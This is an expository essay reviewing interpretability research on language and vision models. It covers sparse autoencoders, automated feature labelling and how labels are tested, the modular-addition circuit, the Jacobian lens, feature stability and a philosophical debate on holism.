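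In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it.

Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers have another language model label them, as they did with the protein features. They give it the passages that activate a feature most, mark how strongly each token activates it, and ask for a short description of what the passages have in common. The labels can be wrong or too broad. The method also favours existing vocabulary, because the labelling model learned its words from people.

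### A network that adds with sines and cosines

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues gave one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

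On an ordinary clock, we can do such sums by turning the hand. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn and 90 degrees more, so the answer is 3. The network had learned to do much the same. It represented each number $a$ by $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$, which give the position of a hand on a circle, and combined two numbers using identities from school trigonometry, such as

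$$\cos(\omega(a+b))=\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)-\sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

It then scored each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

A single clock hand would distinguish answers poorly, because with 113 hours the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answers next to it score 0.998. The network used five hands, which move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far per hour as an ordinary hand. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answers next to it score about −2.

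Nanda and colleagues found that these five waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the waves harmed the network's performance, while removing other frequencies did not. So the explanation passes both of Freiesleben's tests, even though the network spreads its representation of the waves across many neurons.

The mathematics was centuries old, but people didn't expect to find it in a network trained to add. A researcher with a fixed list of concepts such as "even number" and "carry the one" would have found a large residual and might have thought it was alien. The familiar concept of waves was enough to explain it, once someone thought to look for them. But this case was unusually easy, because the task has an exact mathematical structure and researchers can check all 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

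Researchers have since found similar methods in language models. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, and that this representation affects the sums they produce. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It used two paths, both easy to describe in ordinary words. One estimated the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5.

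Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday. An autoencoder could represent the circle as seven separate features, one for each day. Each feature would have an accurate name, but the seven names would leave out the circle, which explains how the model gets its answer.

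### What the rebuilt activations leave out

Researchers measure how much an autoencoder misses by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and running the rest of the model as usual. When OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This loss is substantial, but such a model still has much more than a tenth of the ability.

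Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The concepts they missed included some that people already understand and can easily name. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even with 34 million features.

Losses add up when researchers replace more than one layer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers built a substitute for an 18-layer model, with named features in place of the neurons at every layer. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. When the researchers applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they felt it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

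More recent figures for an image model look better. Qin and colleagues tested an existing autoencoder on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When CLIP used activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, its average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.6% on six standard tests and from 71.1% to 69.5% on six tests with finer categories. But choosing one category from a list is easier than predicting text, and these accuracy figures don't show whether CLIP's individual decisions stayed the same.

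Engels, Logan Riggs and Tegmark examined the error left by sparse autoencoders in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones, which would be surprising if the error consisted only of rare features that the smaller ones had no room for. About half of the error could be predicted from the original activations by a simple linear formula. The other half contained fewer undiscovered features, and the researchers suggest that the autoencoder itself introduces some of it. This half also accounted for a proportionate share of the model's loss in performance.

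A more basic problem is that autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, with different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures, along with features that never activate, duplicates, and broad features that split into narrower ones. If two equally good autoencoders give us different features to name, both lists can be useful, but neither can be the definitive list of the model's concepts or tell us how many it has.

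### What the components of a small model respond to

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studies the components a model already has rather than using an autoencoder, which would be one more network to explain. Most of the measurements come from a 12-layer model with 46,080 components. Each component is either a neuron or an attention channel, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

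How many components we have to explain depends on how we count. Suppose one component adds 9 to a token's score, 101 others add 1 each, and 100 more subtract 1 each. The total is 10, and the first component alone supplies 90% of it. If we ignore the signs, the contributions add up to 210, and we need 181 components to reach 90%. In Oskin's model, a typical prediction needed 53 components by the first count and 23,971 by the second.

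Oskin then switched components off to see which ones mattered. Removing the 13 largest contributors was typically enough to change the prediction. Using a search, Oskin also found that a set of eight components could typically produce the same token when every other component at that position was set to zero, while eight random components never did.

These small numbers make naming look much more manageable, but eight names wouldn't necessarily explain a prediction, because the components at all other positions kept running as normal. Oskin also tested only fairly confident predictions, and the search needed the model's answer to find the set. When Oskin repeated the search from a random starting set, about a fifth of the pairs of successful sets had no components in common, so the same token may have several different short explanations.

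Oskin gives two figures for how much of the model can be named, and they measure different things. The first is based on the tokens whose scores each component raises. About 48% of the components counted as nameable, because they contributed to predictions often enough and favoured a coherent enough group of tokens. A group counted as coherent if its tokens occur in similar places in the training text. Typical groups were first names, units of measurement and negated verbs such as "didn't". Nobody asked people to name the groups. Nearly all the components in the last layer were active enough to characterise, but only 1% or 2% of the neurons in the first layers were.

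The second figure concerns what neurons respond to. Oskin placed many common tokens at the same position in different texts, recorded how strongly each one activated a neuron, and kept the 40 that activated it most. A program then used the tokens' embeddings to check which of the 40 belonged together. On average, 11 did, and they accounted for 28% of the neuron's total response to the 40.

Concepts may still explain some of the nearly three quarters of a neuron's behavior that this check leaves unexplained. The check detects words that can stand in for one another, such as "red" and "blue", but misses those related in other ways. Oskin's example is "corner", which can belong to a street, a room or a bed. A person would see what connects "street", "room" and "bed", but the embeddings of these words need not be similar.

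Oskin thinks the unexplained 72% of the neuron's response is largely grammar. To test this, Oskin estimates which earlier components made each token activate the neuron, then sorts the tokens by how many layers the signal travelled. The resulting groups match parts of speech better than random groups do, and include auxiliary verbs, degree adverbs and words that begin sentences. Linguists already have names for all of these, so if Oskin is right, much of the unexplained response could be described without any new concept.

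The evidence for this is still weak in the main model. Given a token that drove the neuron and another token, the method ranked the first higher only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. It reached 83% in a version of the model with a different activation function. Some of the published groups are also hard to recognise as categories. One contains "He", "We", "It" and "The", which often open sentences, but also "Zhang" and "Pad". Another consists of "death", "Red", "name", "home", "time" and "by". Giving such groups to linguists, mixed with random ones, would show whether people can name them.

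Much of the model's remaining activity seems to carry information from layer to layer in a standard way. Oskin found that a fixed linear formula accounts for 74% of the length of the change a typical layer makes, or about 55% of its variance, the measure used for autoencoders. When the formula's output replaced one layer's output, the predicted token stayed the same 92% of the time. We can describe what the formula does overall in a sentence, but for each layer it consists of about 590,000 numbers (768 × 768), and most of them will never have names.

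### The part that a model can put into words

Anthropic's Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the features that a model is ready to talk about. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and a thousand texts:

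$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t .$$

Combining this with the model's final scoring step gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary, similar to the word directions that researchers matched between vision and language models. Averaging over many texts filters out effects specific to one context.

For instance, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken intermediate step, such swaps changed the answer as intended 70% of the time.

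About 25 of these directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. To find out what the rest of the activations do, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in one language and replaced the direction for that language with the direction for another. The table shows the result of replacing "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage.

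| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

So the model used the word-like representation of the language to answer questions about it, but could write in the language without that representation. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active directions at each position, the model could still judge sentiment, recognise grammatical sentences and answer multiple-choice questions, but it became much worse at translation, summarisation and multi-step reasoning. Autoencoder features outside the word-like part mostly related to syntax and bookkeeping, which fits Oskin's guess about grammar.

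Activity outside this 10% can still represent concepts that people can name. Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the activations for ordinary concepts such as countries, and typically only 6% or 7% of the variance in a concept's representation lay along the word directions. But this small part had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one test, swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

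People can also describe things that a model handles outside its word-like part. In another test, the model continued text with lines of roughly equal length, so it had to track the number of characters in each line. No number appeared among the leading word directions while it did so. But a line's character count is an ordinary human concept, and the model gave the correct number when the researchers asked for it.

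When the researchers asked the model about the line length, the number appeared along the word directions, and changing it there changed the answer. Making the same change while the model was writing did not change where it broke the line. The model answered accurately, but its answer relied on a representation it had not used when deciding where to break the line. This matters for anyone who hopes to explain a model by asking it questions.

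The Jacobian lens can only find concepts whose name is a single token. "Prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine. Gurnee and colleagues also found readings they could not interpret, and they do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something they failed to recognise. They did not count how often this happens, so we can't tell from their results how much of the model's reasoning uses features for which people have no concept.

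### Models trained to use named concepts

Engineers can also train a model so that its features are easier to name from the start. Qin and colleagues did this with a version of CLIP that represents each picture with 55,296 numbers, none of which can be negative. After training, fewer than 1% of them were active for a typical picture. The new model averaged 75.6% accuracy on the standard tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary version, but was somewhat worse at matching pictures with captions. People still have to name the features afterwards, but there is no reconstruction error because no autoencoder has to rebuild the activations.

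In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead named the concepts before training the model. Their company, Guide Labs, collected hundreds of millions of short descriptions from millions of documents and merged them into a library of more than 33,000 concepts. A program then marked where these concepts occur in over a trillion tokens of text, far more than people could have labelled by hand. The researchers used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

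Just before the final scoring step, Steerling-8B represents its current state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. Each token's score therefore splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and a contribution from the remainder. The remainder is a side channel like those in bottleneck networks. On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

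Madsen and colleagues also asked people whether the concepts in the library made sense, and measured how much their answers agreed. As with the two pathologists, agreement is evidence that people understand a concept's name the same way, but not that the model uses the concept that way.

As the models grew, more of their predictions went through concepts and less through the remainder. This gives some support to the view that people can keep up with larger models by extending their vocabulary. But as with the "street" score, the average can hide decisions that depend on the remainder. Suppose one token scores 10, with 6 points from named concepts and 4 from the remainder, while the runner-up scores 8, with 7 from named concepts and 1 from the remainder. Most of both scores comes from named concepts, but the runner-up would win on those alone, so the model's choice depends on the remainder.

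## Tests of whether the names are accurate

A language model's labels for features are guesses, and a label that fits a feature's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. Naming features afterwards can explain a network only if the names are right, so researchers have developed several ways to check them.

In the most common test, a second language model is given only a feature's label and some new text, and predicts how strongly each token will activate the feature. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Two simpler versions take less compute. In detection, the model predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate it.

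These scores depend on which passages the test includes. Suppose a feature is active on 100 words in a text of 10,000. The ten strongest activations all come from words about weddings, so the labelling model writes "weddings". The whole text looks like this:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Words about weddings | 40 | 10 |
| Other words | 60 | 9,890 |

If we test the label on the five strongest words and five random ones, it gets all ten right about 97% of the time, because a random word is rarely one of the 70 that the label gets wrong. But the label misses most of the words that activate the feature. Two other measures reveal this:

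$$\text{precision}=\frac{40}{40+10}=0.80,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{40}{40+60}=0.40 .$$

Precision is the share of words fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating words that fit the label. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. In this example, it is 0.53. If the other 60 activating words are about funerals and graduations, "ceremonies" is a better label. Even if it also fits 30 words that don't activate the feature, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.77 and its F1 score is 0.87.

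A label can pass all these tests even if the feature has no effect on the rest of the network. Researchers therefore also intervene on the feature, as in Freiesleben's second test. They strengthen, weaken or replace its activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies.

### Labels for single neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6%. For each one, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the label.

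The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels did contain real information. Labels with higher original scores did no better on the new test. (All 300 had original scores of at least 0.8, though, and such a narrow range makes any relationship hard to detect.)

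For the interventions, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one run of the model into another. For instance, the model might continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons represent the year, copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran these tests on labels for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels affected the answer about as much as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, but it took hundreds of them, and the researchers found no task where changing just one was enough.

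This result counts against the labels, but part of the problem was that they described single neurons. If a model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, we can't learn how to change the concept from even a perfect description of one of them. Most labelling work has since moved from neurons to the features found with sparse autoencoders.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for labels. More than 30% of the labels in the full collection contain the phrase "related to". One label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. The researchers suggest a programming language might work better. People could still name a feature after describing it this way, just as they can with a formula.

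Later tests are harder to pass by luck. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses separate articles for writing and testing the labels and includes weak activations as well as strong ones. The test also includes passages that activate a similar feature but not the labelled one. If the labelled feature responds to coffee and the similar one to tea, the label "hot drinks" might do well against random passages but fail on these.

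### The coffee feature and the coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 automatically labelled features. One feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved largely as its label implied. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

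A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The normal model wrote about a coffin, while the altered model used words such as "casket" instead. The altered model could still express the idea, but not with "coff", which supported labelling the feature as the token "coff" rather than as references to coffee. Similarly, a feature labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

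Interventions can mislead too. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened a feature labelled "tennis", the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer. The model talked about tennis only when they doubled the strength. A researcher who tested only the first strength would have rejected a label that the second supports.

They also compared five coffee features from layer 18. For each feature, they chose ten words that fit its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés and coffee culture. By their figures, the feature with the matching label responded more strongly than the other four on only two of the five word lists. So the labels identified the general topic but were little help in telling the features apart.

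Ronge and colleagues say that their examples are not representative, so we can't use them to estimate how many labels are wrong. The examples do show that some errors are easy to find.

### Features for letters

A computer can easily check whether a token begins with "b", so first letters allow a much larger test. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 168,964 tokens and 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they looked at the features that were active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter, and picked the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

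The 26 letters and 36 autoencoders made 936 pairs, and the feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of them. Most of the features were broader. The feature for "b", for instance, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Tokens with the letter in second place were especially common, so Zhang and colleagues say the autoencoders learned roughly "the letter near the start".

The selection rule partly explains why so many features were too broad. A feature could miss at most 30% of a letter's tokens, but it could include any number of other tokens. First letters are also an unusual concept for a language model, which receives whole tokens and has to learn their spelling indirectly. We shouldn't expect the 5% figure to hold for concepts such as "coffee".

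Zhang and colleagues also looked for rules that describe the features. A rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. A drop like this can happen when tokens outside the feature far outnumber those in it. Suppose a rule correctly includes 93% of a feature's 2,000 tokens and wrongly includes 2% of 150,000 others. It would include 1,860 right tokens and 3,000 wrong ones, for an F1 score of 0.54.

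The same study found that some features do fit into ordinary categories. For each feature, the researchers looked for the narrowest other feature that was active on at least 70% of the same tokens. When that other feature was specific, meaning active on less than 1% of all tokens, it represented a more general category in 70% of cases. For example, features for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. But for 87% of features, the other feature was wide rather than specific.

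### Wrong names, coarse names and missing names

A poor score doesn't show why a name failed. Sometimes the name is wrong. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled as references to climate change that was active on more than 96% of tokens. Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", responded mainly to words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not to "coffee" on its own. We can describe this second feature correctly in a few ordinary words, so the mistake shows only that the labelling model described the feature badly.

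Other names are too broad. Three features in different layers of Llama all had the label "references to coffee", although they responded to different parts of the same text and affected the model differently. The label was roughly right for at least some of them, but it left out their differences, which a longer description might include.

A feature may also have no short name. The "b" feature may be an example, because "the letter near the start" is only a rough description and the more exact rule failed on the full vocabulary. Of these failures, only this one supports the claim about extended vocabulary, but one failed search for a rule doesn't prove that no good description exists.

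Researchers could tell these cases apart by writing several labels of different lengths for the same feature and scoring each on new text. If another label of the same length does much better, the original label was wrong. If the score rises steadily as the label gets longer, the original was too coarse. If even a page of description scores poorly, people may need examples or a formula instead, or they may not be able to name the feature at all.

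### Plausible labels for untrained networks

Even accurate labels may be little evidence of what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on ordinary language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

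For the largest model, the labels scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The difference between random and trained weights was larger for small models. In a control, the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, and the labels then scored little better than guessing.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network still starts from the same list of numbers whenever it reads the same word, so a feature can respond to that word without the network having learned anything. Heap and colleagues also show why random layers need not destroy such features. If a list of activations $x$ is a sum of a few feature directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, with strengths $z$, then multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

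$$x=Dz\quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx=(WD)z .$$

The directions change, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, which seemed to preserve or even strengthen the structure in the researchers' small experiments.

Labels for random networks can be correct but trivial. A label such as "the word 'salt'" would score well in both trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features. In random models, they mostly kept responding to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues also mention a 2024 study of chess models, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

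So the features of trained models may still be meaningful, but we can't tell from a high average score whether we have named what the network learned or just the words it was given. Interventions can help, because a random network produces gibberish whether or not someone changes a feature.

### Different features from the same data

A name can also be accurate for a feature that another autoencoder would not find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found the 30% overlap using autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. They saw the same problem across three language models and two training datasets. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the active features were more stable than those that keep only the strongest few.

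How serious the low overlap is depends on what counts as the same feature. Under a rule that *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adapts from their work, each feature gets at most one partner in the other autoencoder, and the similarity between the two has to exceed 0.7. Suppose one autoencoder finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

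$$\tfrac13(2,2,1),\qquad \tfrac13(-2,1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(1,-2,2).$$

Ignoring signs, every similarity between the two sets is either 0.33 or 0.67, so the autoencoders share no features. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space and differ only in how they divide it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that something like this happens in real models. In a large comparison across models, layers and types of autoencoder, the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but together they reflected spaces that different autoencoders repeatedly found. This is a good reply to the worry that autoencoders invent their features, but it also means that some names should refer to a whole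 space, since the individual features within it are partly arbitrary. Features with little effect individually may still matter together if there are enough of them.

More training can also make features more stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, and about 56% when 128 could. When 256 could be active, almost none were stable at any point in training. Six statistics from a single autoencoder predicted which features would be stable with an AUC of 0.869, so researchers could choose which features to name first without training many autoencoders. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare features and those tied to a particular context vary more. Stable features therefore tend to be easier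 to name, and a test that uses only those will make naming look easier than it is.

### Whether a feature has a meaning of its own

Labeling each feature separately assumes that each feature has a meaning independent of the others. Philosophers call this view atomism. According to holism, a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Jumbly Grindrod defends a form of holism about language models in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026). Models place words with similar meanings close together, and Grindrod thinks a word's meaning in a model consists in how close it is to other words.

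Grindrod argues that being able to rebuild something from parts doesn't make them parts of its meaning. An autoencoder might represent a model's activations for "king" as a sum of features such as "royal" and "masculine", which could suggest that the word gets its meaning from these features. But we could also print every English word on paper, cut the sheets into columns and reuse the same columns to rebuild many words, even though the columns mean nothing.

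Grindrod also examines individual features. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, a small model had only four noticeably active features. Their labels concerned forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and physical actions. The last label seemed partly wrong, since the feature's strongest examples were verbs for what parts of the body do, as in "eyes fluttered shut". The "grow" feature supplied nearly all of the core meaning, so the word hardly breaks down into simpler ones. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually tidy. He concludes that features are more like additional words than building blocks. Like words, they also lie near others with similar meanings.

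One difficulty is that a network of meanings might need infinitely many members, because there are infinitely many directions between any two features. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". But this is an intuition about human meanings, so it doesn't show whether a model uses directions that mean nothing to people.

Holism in this sense suggests that a label should describe how a feature differs from its neighbours, which the labels for the five coffee features didn't do. Labels can still be useful if holism is true, just as dictionaries help people by defining words one at a time, even if holism is true of language.

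Grindrod's argument doesn't address whether a feature's meaning depends on the other features active at the same moment, but experiments bear on this question. In autoencoders that keep only the strongest few features, a feature can be inactive because others outrank it. In one such autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues found that the feature for "s near the start" was inactive on 682 tokens beginning with "s". A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them instead. We therefore also need to know about the second feature to predict when the first will be active.

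Two features can also pick out something together that neither picks out alone. Zhang and colleagues looked at the tokens on which two features were both active, and found a rule that fitted well for 31% of these overlaps. For example, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting, and their overlap was close to "add, insert, delete", with an F1 score of 0.94. The researchers could not identify a meaning for other overlaps, even when the features were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict. People can easily describe "add, insert, delete", but they would not find it by naming the two features separately, however accurate the names were.
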